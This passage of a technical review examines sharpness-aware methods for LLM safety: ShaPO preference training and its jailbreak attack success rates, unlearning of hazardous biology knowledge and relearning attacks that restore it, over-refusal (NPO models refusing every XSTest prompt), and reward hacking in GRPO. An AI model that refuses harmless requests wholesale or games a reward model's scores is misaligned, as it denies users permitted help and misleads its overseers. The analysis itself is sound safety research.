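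It is unclear how well the probe direction captures safety, especially in the larger models. Yang and colleagues list the tokens that each direction most resembles. These include "illeg" and "Warning" for Pythia-2.8B, and are mostly swear words for Llama-3.2-3B, along with "immoral" and "misogyn". For Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, most are unrelated fragments such as "Specifier" and "blackColor". These lists are weak evidence either way, because a direction can separate safe from unsafe responses without resembling any readable word. ShaPO also compares neurons from every layer with a direction measured at the last one, although later layers can transform what an early neuron adds.

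A perturbation experiment gives better support for this selection of neurons. Yang and colleagues perturbed only the highest-ranked neurons and measured how much of the worst-case rise in the alignment loss this reproduced. Perturbing fewer than 0.5% of the neurons reproduced over 80% of the rise, and perturbing the top 1% reproduced over 90%. Random sets of the same size reproduced much less.

Even a random set of neurons would produce a disproportionate share of the rise. If every set gets the same radius, the first-order rise is $\rho\|g_S\|$, where $g_S$ is the part of the gradient that belongs to the set. Because squared norms add across separate sets, a random 0.5% of the neurons would account for about 7% of the rise. To reach 80%, the selected neurons must hold 64% of the squared gradient norm, which is still a very large share for so few neurons.

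By the same arithmetic, selecting neurons may not change the perturbation much. If the top 1% accounts for 90% of the rise, it has 81% of the squared gradient. A SAM perturbation of all the neurons would then already be concentrated in the selected ones, and its cosine with a perturbation of only those neurons would be 0.9.

### The selective update

ShaPO computes SAM's normalised perturbation using only $g_S$, the selected neurons' part of the gradient. It then updates every weight, including the unselected ones, using the gradient at the perturbed point. Because the selected neurons lie throughout the network, perturbing them changes the hidden states. ShaPO therefore can't reuse those states as logits-SAM does and needs a full second pass, though it takes a perturbed step only once in every five. An advantage of perturbing these neurons is that it changes the Jacobian inside the network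 as well as the residual. In image classification with noisy labels, Baek and colleagues traced most of SAM's benefit to its effect on the Jacobian.

Yang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect safer models. Near a point where the gradient vanishes, the loss stays below a threshold $c$ as long as the weights move less than

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{2\,(c - L(\theta))}{\lambda_{\max}}}$$

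where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Cutting this eigenvalue to a quarter would double the safe distance. But the derivation uses the Hessian for all the weights, while ShaPO acts on the curvature of the selected ones, so the result doesn't protect against changes elsewhere in the model. The threshold also applies to the preference loss, and a low loss on preference pairs doesn't guarantee a safe answer to a new prompt.

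### Two versions of the loss

The first version, ShaPO-T, applies the perturbation to a loss based on the probabilities of the response tokens. The simplest such loss is DPO, and its noise-resistant variants can be used in the same way.

The second version, ShaPO-R, takes its supervision from a reward model $R$. It converts the difference between the two responses' scores into a target probability:

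$$t = \sigma\big(\beta_r\,[R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)]\big)$$

The language model has its own probability $p_\theta$ of preferring $y_w$, which comes from the difference between its scores for the two responses. Training brings $p_\theta$ towards the target by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}} = -\big[t\log p_\theta + (1-t)\log(1-p_\theta)\big]$$

If the model's score is the reward implied by DPO, then $p_\theta = \sigma(m)$, and a target of 1 gives the ordinary DPO loss. A target of 0.3 would pull the margin $m$ towards $-0.85$, regardless of the order the annotator chose.

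In practice, most of the soft targets are close to 0 or 1. Yang and colleagues set $\beta_r$ to 10, so a score difference of 0.5 gives a target of 0.993, and many differences in their training set are far larger. ShaPO-R therefore amounts to training on pairs that the reward model has relabelled.

*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) treats learning from reward-model scores as a training method in its own right, so a fair baseline for ShaPO-R would use the same reward targets without the perturbation. The paper also warns that this method needs a reliable reward model, which developers must train on preference data that may be noisy.

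### Four data-side baselines

Yang and colleagues compare ShaPO with plain DPO and with four losses that change how training treats the preference labels.

IPO (identity preference optimisation) addresses overfitting. As Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out, if one response always wins in the data, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward. DPO's optimal model then gives the losing response a probability of zero, however strong the penalty on drift. This happens easily when each pair has only a few judgements, because a response that 80% of people prefer may win every recorded comparison. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared error, equivalent to

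$$\left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap from the DPO margin and $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. With $\tau = 0.1$, training aims for a gap of 5 and pulls back any pair that exceeds it.

The next two losses assume that annotators swapped a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pairs. Let $\mathcal{L}(m)$ be the DPO loss for a pair as labelled and $\mathcal{L}(-m)$ its loss with the responses swapped. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit to Eric Mitchell, mixes the two:

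$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(m) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(-m)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the best margin is about 2.2, where the model gives the labelled order a probability of 90%.

Chowdhury and colleagues show that this mixture is a biased estimate of the loss on clean data. Their own method, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts the second term instead:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(m) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

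If the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is correct and labels are flipped at random, this loss averaged over the noise equals the DPO loss on clean labels. However, in their bound for a simplified class of models, the estimation error grows by a factor of 1.25 when 10% of labels are flipped and by a factor of 5 when 40% are. They assume $\varepsilon$ is known in the theory and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice.

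The fourth baseline, Dr. DPO, needs no flip rate. Wu and colleagues use the loss

$$-\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{\log\sigma(m)}{\beta'}\right)\right]$$

which shifts weight from high-loss pairs to low-loss ones. They recommend $\beta' = 1$ as a default, and Yang and colleagues follow them.

For a batch with the two pairs from earlier, at margins of $-2$ and 2, the gradient weights are:

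| Loss | Weight at −2 | Weight at 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 41 |
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.12 | 7 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.24 | 4 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1 |

The ratio of the weights matters more than their absolute size, since AdamW largely cancels the overall size of the gradient. Although cDPO is meant to handle mislabeled pairs, it concentrates on wrongly ordered pairs even more than DPO does, because it gives little weight to pairs near its target margin.

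### Attack success rates

Yang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. They tested each model on held-out prompts from the same dataset and on four other benchmarks: Do-Not-Answer, HarmBench, SaladBench and the safety part of HH-RLHF. The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts whose responses a safety judge marks as unsafe. They used two judges, MD-Judge and an NVIDIA safety model, and measured win rates with GPT-4.1-mini.

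The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The in-distribution figures come from MD-Judge, and the out-of-distribution figures are averages over both judges and the other four benchmarks.

| Model and test | Before training | DPO | Dr. DPO | ShaPO-T | ShaPO-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, in distribution | 73.31 | 57.14 | 29.95 | 15.16 | 11.40 |
| Pythia-2.8B, out of distribution | 52.30 | 41.21 | 23.90 | 7.71 | 6.91 |
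| Llama-3.2-3B, in distribution | 66.79 | 11.28 | 2.38 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, out of distribution | 46.46 | 8.58 | 1.20 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3-8B, in distribution | 67.54 | 26.57 | 4.39 | 2.76 | 1.13 |
| Llama-3-8B, out of distribution | 46.27 | 22.85 | 2.09 | 1.37 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, in distribution | 32.21 | 20.55 | 2.01 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, out of distribution | 23.02 | 14.39 | 1.05 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

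On Llama-3-8B, ShaPO-R cuts the in-distribution rate from 26.57% with plain DPO to 1.13%. Dr. DPO gets most of that reduction without any perturbation, reaching 4.39%.

The out-of-distribution averages appear to weight each benchmark by its number of prompts. SaladBench has about 21,000 questions, while HarmBench seems to have 200, since its rates are multiples of 0.5%. HarmBench therefore has almost no influence on the average, even though it was the hardest of the four benchmarks for models trained with plain DPO (41% on MD-Judge for Llama-3-8B).

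The treatment of the labels has a strong effect by itself. On all four models, the out-of-distribution rate decreases from cDPO to DPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO, the same order as the ratios in the earlier table. On Llama-3-8B, the rates are 30.7%, 22.85%, 3.97% and 2.09%. One possible reason is noise in the original labels, which Wu and colleagues suspected in Anthropic-HH because Dr. DPO beat DPO there without added label flips. Another is that rDPO and Dr. DPO keep training on pairs that the model already orders as labelled, which makes refusals more certain.

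### Which loss produced the headline results

The headline rows carry only the names ShaPO-T and ShaPO-R, but other results in the paper identify the loss underneath.

On the two smaller models, Yang and colleagues added the selective perturbation to DPO and each of the four data-side losses, and the win rate rose in all ten cases, by 1.36 to 3.48 points. Dr. DPO alone won 52.66% of comparisons on Pythia-2.8B and 83.77% on Llama-3.2-3B. The perturbation raised these rates by 3.48 and 2.11 points, to 56.14% and 85.88%. These are the headline win rates for ShaPO-T, so the headline results build on Dr. DPO. Plain DPO with the perturbation reached 45.59% and 75.62%.

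A separate ablation on Llama-3-8B applied the selective perturbation to plain DPO. Its in-distribution rate on MD-Judge was 27.32%, about ten times the headline ShaPO-T rate of 2.76%, so that figure can't come from plain DPO on this model either.

The evidence for ShaPO-R is just as direct. In the reward ablation on Llama-3-8B, a variant based on Dr. DPO has rates of 1.13% on MD-Judge and 0.13% on the NVIDIA judge, the same as the headline ShaPO-R row.

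Dr. DPO is therefore the right baseline for the headline rows, at least where the figures match. On Llama-3-8B, it accounts for 93% of the in-distribution improvement from DPO to ShaPO-T. The unsafe rate then falls from 4.39% with Dr. DPO to 2.76% with ShaPO-T. These rates fit a test set of 798 prompts, so the drop is about 13 fewer unsafe answers, which is less than two standard errors.

The evidence for the perturbation is much stronger on Pythia-2.8B. Adding it to Dr. DPO lowered the out-of-distribution average from 23.90% to 7.71%, and the in-distribution rate measured by the NVIDIA judge from 18.17% to 1.76%. Sampling error can't explain differences that large. But the published controls for where to perturb use plain DPO on Llama-3-8B, so it's unknown whether perturbing safety-linked neurons rather than arbitrary weights mattered on Pythia-2.8B.

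In the paper's February preprint, Yang and colleagues wrote that data-centric methods alone can't address robustness failures. In their ICML abstract, they describe the optimisation problem as complementary to uncertainty in the data. The abstract's description fits the results better, particularly on the three newer models, where the data-side loss accounts for most of the improvement.

### Selective, uniform and random perturbations

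The ablation on Llama-3-8B isolates the perturbation by keeping the DPO loss fixed and changing only which weights it moves. The figures are attack success rates in per cent:

| Weights perturbed | In distribution, MD-Judge | In distribution, NVIDIA | Out of distribution, MD-Judge | Out of distribution, NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 26.57 | 14.41 | 28.78 | 16.91 |
| Random selection | 26.89 | 14.34 | 28.56 | 16.87 |
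| All (uniform) | 25.56 | 13.03 | 26.83 | 15.12 |
| Safety-linked selection | 27.32 | 13.91 | 26.31 | 14.12 |

Selective perturbation lowered the out-of-distribution rate by 2.47 points on MD-Judge and 2.79 on the NVIDIA judge. Uniform perturbation achieved 79% of the first reduction and 64% of the second, so most of the benefit didn't depend on finding safety-linked neurons. Such a small difference is expected from the motivating measurement, because a uniform perturbation should already fall mainly on the selected neurons.

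In distribution, uniform perturbation did best on both judges. The selective version produced about six more unsafe answers than plain DPO according to MD-Judge, a difference well within sampling error. The out-of-distribution tests have so many prompts that sampling error is only a few tenths of a point, but the table doesn't include a measure of variation between training runs. A second random seed could change, and perhaps reverse, the half-point difference between selective and uniform perturbation on MD-Judge.

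The uniform version beat plain DPO in all four columns, so these results don't support the claim that uniform flatness harms robustness. Yang and colleagues wrote in the preprint that it suppresses directions the model needs for unfamiliar prompts. They also described random selection as marginally better than uniform perturbation out of distribution, but in the table it is worse by more than 1.7 points on each judge.

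The random control is weaker than it looks. If all versions used the same radius, perturbing a random 1% of the neurons would raise the loss only about a tenth as much as perturbing all of them, to first order. Such a small perturbation would have little effect even if the neurons' link to safety didn't matter. A fairer control would enlarge the radius until perturbing the random set raised the loss as much as perturbing the selected one. Another would perturb the neurons with the largest gradients, chosen without a probe, to test whether the selected neurons' link to safety matters or only their influence on the loss. Yang and colleagues don't report the radius, so readers can't tell how strong any of these perturbations was.

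ShaPO's training margins grew at least as fast as those of the best baselines, so its models may have moved further from the reference model in the same number of steps. More training with the ordinary loss might produce part of the reduction in unsafe answers. A comparison at equal margins would be useful here too.

### Reward supervision and the perturbation

The reward ablation separates the two changes that turn plain DPO into a basic form of ShaPO-R. In the in-distribution evaluation of Llama-3-8B, scored by MD-Judge, plain DPO had an attack success rate of 26.57%. Replacing the preference labels with the reward model's targets lowered the rate to 18.42%, and adding the selective perturbation reduced it further to 16.32%.

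Reward supervision therefore produced 8.15 of the 10.25 points of improvement, or about 80%. The other 2.10 points amount to about 17 fewer unsafe answers, little more than one standard error. Switching to the version based on Dr. DPO lowered the rate by another 15 points, to the headline figure of 1.13%.

The reward model also had an advantage on this test because its training data, PKU-SafeRLHF, came from the same source as the prompts in the in-distribution benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter model originally scored how harmful a response was, so Yang and colleagues reversed the sign to obtain a reward. ShaPO-R thus learns from a specialized safety model that the plain DPO baseline does not use.

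With the Dr. DPO loss, even the benefit of the reward model is unclear. ShaPO-R had a lower out-of-distribution average than ShaPO-T on Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B, but a higher one on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B.

### Flipped preference labels

To test resistance to noise, Yang and colleagues followed Wu and colleagues' protocol and swapped the two responses in 10%, 20% and 40% of the training pairs, then measured win rates on clean data. Their plots for Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-3B show that ShaPO-R had the highest win rate at every noise level, with a large lead at 40%.

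ShaPO-R's resistance follows from its loss, whatever the perturbation does. Its reward model never sees the flipped labels. If someone swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$, the target changes from $t$ to $1-t$ and the model's probability from $p_\theta$ to $1-p_\theta$. The two terms of the loss change places and their sum stays the same:

$$-\big[(1-t)\log(1-p_\theta) + t\log p_\theta\big] = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}$$

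Flipping labels also leaves the gradient unchanged, so the loss is equally immune to flipped labels at every radius, including zero. Yang and colleagues likewise attribute ShaPO-R's advantage to the independence of its reward signal. The experiment gives good reason to use a trustworthy reward model when one exists, but it provides no evidence about flatness.

ShaPO-T is the relevant test because its loss uses the flipped labels. Yang and colleagues report that it kept a higher win rate than the data-side methods at all noise levels. Without flips, its headline results on these two models match those of Dr. DPO with the perturbation, so the gap between ShaPO-T and Dr. DPO is the best available measure of what the perturbation contributes under noise. However, ShaPO-T may also have had some clean information that Dr. DPO lacked, because its probe learns from safety annotations, which may stay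 correct when the responses in a preference pair are swapped.

Earlier results show how far win rates can vary in this kind of test. When Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH with 40% of the labels flipped, Dr. DPO's accuracy at ordering held-out pairs fell from 66.22% to 58.83%, as expected, but its win rate rose from 56.67% to 61.65%. Heavy label noise is unlikely to have improved the answers, so a gap of a few points between two win-rate curves is weak evidence unless it persists across several training runs.

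### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* that safety training must make models refuse harmful requests without broad over-refusal (refusing harmless ones). Yang and colleagues report no benchmarks for over-refusal or general capability.

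The ShaPO paper argues that the method avoids overly conservative behaviour, on the grounds that win rates rose while attack success rates fell. But it defines a higher win rate as safer and measures it on a safety dataset, where a refusal can easily be the winning answer. A model that had become too cautious could therefore improve on both measures. This matters most for the strongest results, such as Qwen2.5-7B with ShaPO-R, which gave no unsafe answers on Do-Not-Answer according to either judge.

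Other work using the same family of safety data includes such checks. In *SafeDPO*, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and reported both helpfulness and safety. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) used 40% of the human-annotated safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF and also tested mathematics, coding and instruction-following. A useful first test for ShaPO would be a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. Running Dr. DPO and ShaPO-T on the same set would show whether the perturbation makes the model safer or only more likely to refuse.

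## Making unlearned knowledge harder to restore

Unlearning removes chosen knowledge from a trained model, such as private details, copyrighted text or information useful for making weapons. Developers define a forget set, which contains the text to remove, and a retain set, which represents what the model should still know. Ideally, the result would match a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining a large language model is too expensive, so practical methods adjust the existing weights. Later fine-tuning changes those weights again, and SAM is designed to make models robust to this kind of change.

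### Preference training with only rejected responses

The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which directly lowers the log-probability of the forget set. It does so just as strongly for text that the model has already forgotten. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that gradient ascent soon destroys the model's general ability and makes it produce gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

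Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), treats each text in the forget set as a rejected response with no preferred response beside it. Without the preferred response's term, the DPO margin is $m = -\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

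The gradient is that of gradient ascent, with a weight for each text:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[w\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big], \qquad w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

The weight starts at 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is 0.54 once the text's log-probability has fallen by 10, and 0.01 after a fall of 50. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent. For logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues prove that the model's parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

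The experiments on negative preference optimization (NPO) used Llama-2-7B-chat and TOFU, a set of questions about 200 fictitious authors. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO with an added training loss on the retain set (the data the model should still know) produced a model that both statistically resembled one retrained without those authors and kept most of its general ability. The retain loss is important because NPO has no target for what the model should write instead of the forgotten text.

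### Relearning as SAM's inner maximum

Even successful unlearning can be shallow. In a relearning attack, someone fine-tunes the unlearned model on a small part of the forget set, and the rest of the removed knowledge comes back too. If $\theta_u$ stands for the unlearned weights and $\delta$ for the change that fine-tuning makes, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell_{\mathrm{relearn}}(\theta_u+\delta)$$

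Fan and colleagues assume that the attacker's loss is exactly the negative of the forget loss, $\ell_{\mathrm{relearn}} = -\ell_f$. Minimising it then means maximising $\ell_f$. With a limit on the size of $\delta$, a developer who prepares for this attack solves

$$\min_{\theta}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)\right]$$

where $\ell_r$ is the retain loss and $\lambda$ its weight. The first term is the SAM objective applied to the forget loss.

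Both passes of the sharpness-aware step use only the forget loss, and the update then adds the retain gradient, computed at the unperturbed weights. Choosing the perturbation to increase the sum of the two losses would use part of the radius to damage general ability, which is not this attacker's goal.

For a single text, SAM's perturbation is a small fine-tuning step on that text, so the assumption about the attacker is more accurate than it looks. Fine-tuning moves the parameters along $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ to raise the text's log-probability. The NPO gradient has the same direction, and normalisation removes its weight $w$. In a batch, the perturbation differs from fine-tuning because NPO gives little weight to text that the model has already forgotten. The perturbation therefore mostly restores the text the model still remembers best, while an attacker's fine-tuning would push hardest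 on the text that has become least likely.

### Real fine-tuning leaves the ball

The limit on the size of $\delta$ is much less realistic. Fan and colleagues use a radius of 0.01 for models with about 7 billion weights. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, which they use for some of their unlearning runs, the first AdamW step of full fine-tuning moves nearly every weight by about $10^{-5}$. The total distance is about 0.8, or 80 times the radius. A single step at a similar learning rate would therefore take an attacker outside the region that SAM protects. The objective doesn't guarantee any protection after that, so only experiments can show whether it exists.

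Later fine-tuning can also restore unlearned knowledge when the new data is unrelated to it. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed hazardous biology knowledge from a model, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics (GSM8K) or news classification (AGNews), and the knowledge returned. A weight change at right angles to the forget gradient leaves the forget loss unchanged to first order, so any damage it does must come from curvature in directions that SAM's single perturbation doesn't explore.

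Fan and colleagues did try unrelated data, and NPO with SAM kept more of its unlearning than plain NPO on AGNews, GSM8K and SST2, a sentiment dataset. That attack was light, at 60 samples for one epoch. Wang and colleagues continued until the model had learned the new task as well as an ordinary model would. Their own remedy is a penalty that makes the unlearned model stationary on one fine-tuning dataset:

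$$\lambda\,\Big\|\nabla_{w}\,\ell(w\circ\theta;\,D)\big|_{w=1}\Big\|^2$$

Here $w$ is a single number that scales the model's output, and $\ell$ is the loss on the fine-tuning data $D$. The reported gain in robustness over the unlearning method RMU averages 23% across six fine-tuning tasks, even though training used only one unrelated dataset.

### Smoothing methods compared on hazardous knowledge

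In their main experiment, Fan and colleagues used Zephyr-7B-beta and the biology part of WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons. The forget set was biosecurity text and the retain set was general text from Wikipedia. They measured unlearning effectiveness as 1 minus accuracy on WMDP, and remaining ability as accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

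They compared SAM with four other ways of smoothing the forget loss:

- Randomised smoothing averages the loss over random Gaussian perturbations, three per step.
- A gradient penalty adds $\rho\|\nabla\ell_f\|$ to the loss.
- Curvature regularisation penalises the change in the gradient after a short move along it.
- Weight averaging takes the mean of several checkpoints from late in training.

The table gives unlearning effectiveness before and after relearning, averaged over five random draws of the relearning data.

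| Method | MMLU | Before attack | 20 samples, 1 epoch | 40 samples, 1 epoch | 60 samples, 1 epoch | 20 samples, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| with SAM | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| with randomised smoothing | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| with curvature regularisation | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
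| with gradient penalty | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| with weight averaging | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

SAM performs best or ties for best against every attack. If about 0.36 is the level at which nothing remains of the unlearning, SAM preserved roughly 60% of the effect after three epochs on 20 samples, but only about a quarter after one epoch on 60. It makes relearning harder but does not prevent it. Weight averaging, which needs no extra gradient computation, does nearly as well as SAM against the lightest attack but much worse when the attack runs for three epochs.

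The gap between SAM and the gradient penalty may reflect how strongly each correction was applied. The gradient of $\rho\|\nabla\ell_f\|$ is $\rho H\hat g$, so when the penalty's coefficient equals SAM's radius, the two methods make the same update to first order in the radius. But the stated search range for the coefficient was 1 to 10, while SAM's radius was 0.01. The table therefore compares SAM with a much stronger version of the same correction, and a penalty with a coefficient near 0.01 might do as well as SAM.

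Another difficulty is that all the methods score about 0.74 before the attack. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that guesses scores 0.75, and forgetting beyond that point doesn't change the score. SAM may have made the forget text less likely than plain NPO did. Its perturbation makes forgotten text more likely again, which raises the weight $w$ in the second pass, so the model keeps training on text that would have had little effect under plain NPO. A useful control would be to train with plain NPO until the forget text is equally unlikely, then repeat the attack.

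SAM also helped two other unlearning methods. For gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, effectiveness after three epochs of relearning rose from 0.36 to 0.53, so the benefit doesn't depend on NPO's preference form. For RMU, which pushes the model's hidden states on forget text towards random vectors, it rose only from 0.36 to 0.41. RMU updates just three of the 32 layers, while the attacker can change them all. NPO with SAM was the most robust method in these tests, but it was also among those that lost the most general knowledge, scoring 0.42 on MMLU against RMU's 0.57.

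### Copyrighted text and adversarial prompts

The gains were smaller on MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting the Harry Potter books (Books) and BBC news articles (News). It measures verbatim memory, or how well the model continues the original text, and knowledge memory, or how well it answers questions about the text. On Books, verbatim memory was originally 99.6, and relearning brought it back to 67.5 with NPO and 58.4 with SAM. On News, it was originally 58.3, and relearning brought it back to 56.6 with NPO and 51.5 with SAM, which is still nearly 90% of the original score.

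In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) repeated the Books test with NPO and SAM among their baselines and found even less benefit. Utility here means the model's knowledge of the retain set.

| Method | Verbatim, 50 steps | Knowledge, 50 steps | Utility, 50 steps | Verbatim, 100 steps | Knowledge, 100 steps | Utility, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
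| NPO | 3.2 | 0.3 | 32.6 | 20.6 | 34.1 | 61.3 |
| NPO with retain loss | 3.5 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 17.6 | 33.8 | 57.4 |
| NPO with SAM | 3.5 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 15.6 | 35.4 | 60.7 |
| PRISM | 0.7 | 0.3 | 46.6 | 6.8 | 33.0 | 63.2 |

After 100 relearning steps, SAM beats NPO with a retain loss by two points on verbatim memory and does slightly worse on knowledge. After 50 steps, the SAM model's utility had dropped from 32.8 to 8.7. A model with such low utility answers few questions on any topic, so its low scores on the forget set are weak evidence of robust unlearning.

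PRISM, the method that Yan and colleagues propose, still perturbs the weights as SAM does, but it also removes the part of the forget gradient that conflicts with the retain gradient. With $g_f$ and $g_r$ for the two gradients, the forget part of the update becomes

$$g_f - \frac{\langle g_f, g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

A third component trains the hidden states to satisfy a probe that recognises harmful content. Removing the weight perturbation raised PRISM's verbatim memory after 100 steps from 6.8 to 16.7. Removing the gradient correction raised it to 15.7 and lowered utility after 50 steps to 1.3. The perturbation clearly helped here, but only when combined with protection for the retained knowledge.

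Evidence on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract forbidden answers, is also mixed. Fan and colleagues found that adversarial prefixes seriously weakened plain NPO but had no effect on NPO with SAM. Yan and colleagues tested three other attacks on Llama-2-7B, and under each one NPO with SAM gave harmful answers slightly more often than plain NPO. Both models refused every prompt on XSTest, a test for excessive refusal, while the original model refused 88%. NPO alone produced that increase, and adding SAM didn't correct it.

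### Hallucinated objects in multimodal models

*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) extends the same idea to models that describe images, treating the naming of objects that aren't in the picture as something to unlearn. Its method, SARE, builds on EFUF, which applies gradient ascent to phrases about nonexistent objects and ordinary training to accurate phrases and whole captions. Like Fan and colleagues' method, SARE perturbs the weights only for the loss on the material to be unlearned, here the hallucinated phrases. The two losses that preserve ability are computed at the original weights. Training changes only the layers that connect the image encoder to the language model.

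The figures are percentages of captions that mention at least one nonexistent object. Before unlearning, the rate was 49.4% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B and 69.6% for mPLUG-Owl-7B. The last column gives the rate after fine-tuning on about 10,000 samples with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights.

| Model and method | After unlearning | After relearning on 140 samples | After LoRA fine-tuning |
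|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, EFUF | 41.8 | 48.9 | 48.2 |
| LLaVA, SARE | 34.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl, EFUF | 43.6 | 59.1 | 58.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl, SARE | 37.3 | 45.8 | 47.2 |

On LLaVA, relearning undid nearly all of EFUF's improvement but almost none of SARE's. On mPLUG-Owl, SARE gave only partial protection, with its hallucination rate rising by 8.5 points, compared with 15.5 for EFUF. The LoRA result is useful because it represents ordinary adaptation by a developer who isn't trying to restore hallucinations.

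The size of the gains is uncertain because Fang and colleagues report 34.4% for LLaVA in their main results but 29.1% in a separate analysis with the same settings. They also use resistance to relearning as a proxy for sharpness instead of measuring sharpness itself, so their results can't show whether flatness causes that resistance.

### Image classifiers complicate the flatness account

Work on image classifiers gives reason to doubt that a flat forget loss is the whole explanation. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) applied SAM during training, before any unlearning. It reports that on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, gradient ascent on 15% of the data then left 47% accuracy on the retain set, compared with 25% without SAM. But grokked models, which had trained until they suddenly generalised long after fitting their data, did better still, and the paper concludes that flatness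 alone can't account for their advantage.

*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2025) studies SAM during unlearning, with gradient ascent on the forget set and descent on the retain set. SAM normally limits how much a network memorises noise, but Tang and Khanna prove that in a two-layer network it loses this property on the forget set and overfits that set about as much as ordinary gradient descent does. In their experiments with a ResNet-50, ordinary training often forgot more, but SAM kept higher accuracy on everything else and regained less of what it had forgotten under relearning.

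Tang and Khanna then reversed the usual approach with Sharp MinMax, which assigns some of the weights to the forget set and maximises sharpness there, while the other weights learn the retain set with SAM. On ImageNet, a score that combines forgetting with retain and test accuracy rose from 84.6 for SAM to 87.7. They report that the model also withstood relearning, because the damage stayed within the sharp part. In that setting, separating the weights that hold forgotten and retained knowledge made the model resist relearning without a flat forget loss. Nobody has run the same comparison on a language model trained with NPO.

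## Worst-case perturbations when training with a reward model

DPO and ShaPO-R learn from a fixed set of responses. In the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, the language model (the policy) instead writes new responses throughout training, and a reward model scores them. The data therefore change with every update, and perturbing the policy would also change the responses it writes. The reward model is a second network that can be perturbed, since it has its own weights and errors.

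### Reward hacking in group-relative training

The methods below build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt. The policy writes $K$ responses, the reward model gives them scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$, and each response gets an advantage, its score minus the group's average. The update follows

$$\nabla J \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} A_j\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x), \qquad A_j = r_j - \bar r$$

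where $J$ is the expected reward. Scores of 3.0, 1.2, 0.8 and −1.0, for example, give advantages of 2.0, 0.2, −0.2 and −2.0. The first two responses become more likely and the last two less likely. This version is known as Dr.GRPO, because the original also divides by the standard deviation of the scores.

Reward hacking occurs when the policy's reward model score keeps rising while the true quality of its responses stagnates or falls. The reward model was trained on responses from an earlier version of the policy, so it becomes less reliable as the policy changes, and training favours responses that the reward model scores too highly.

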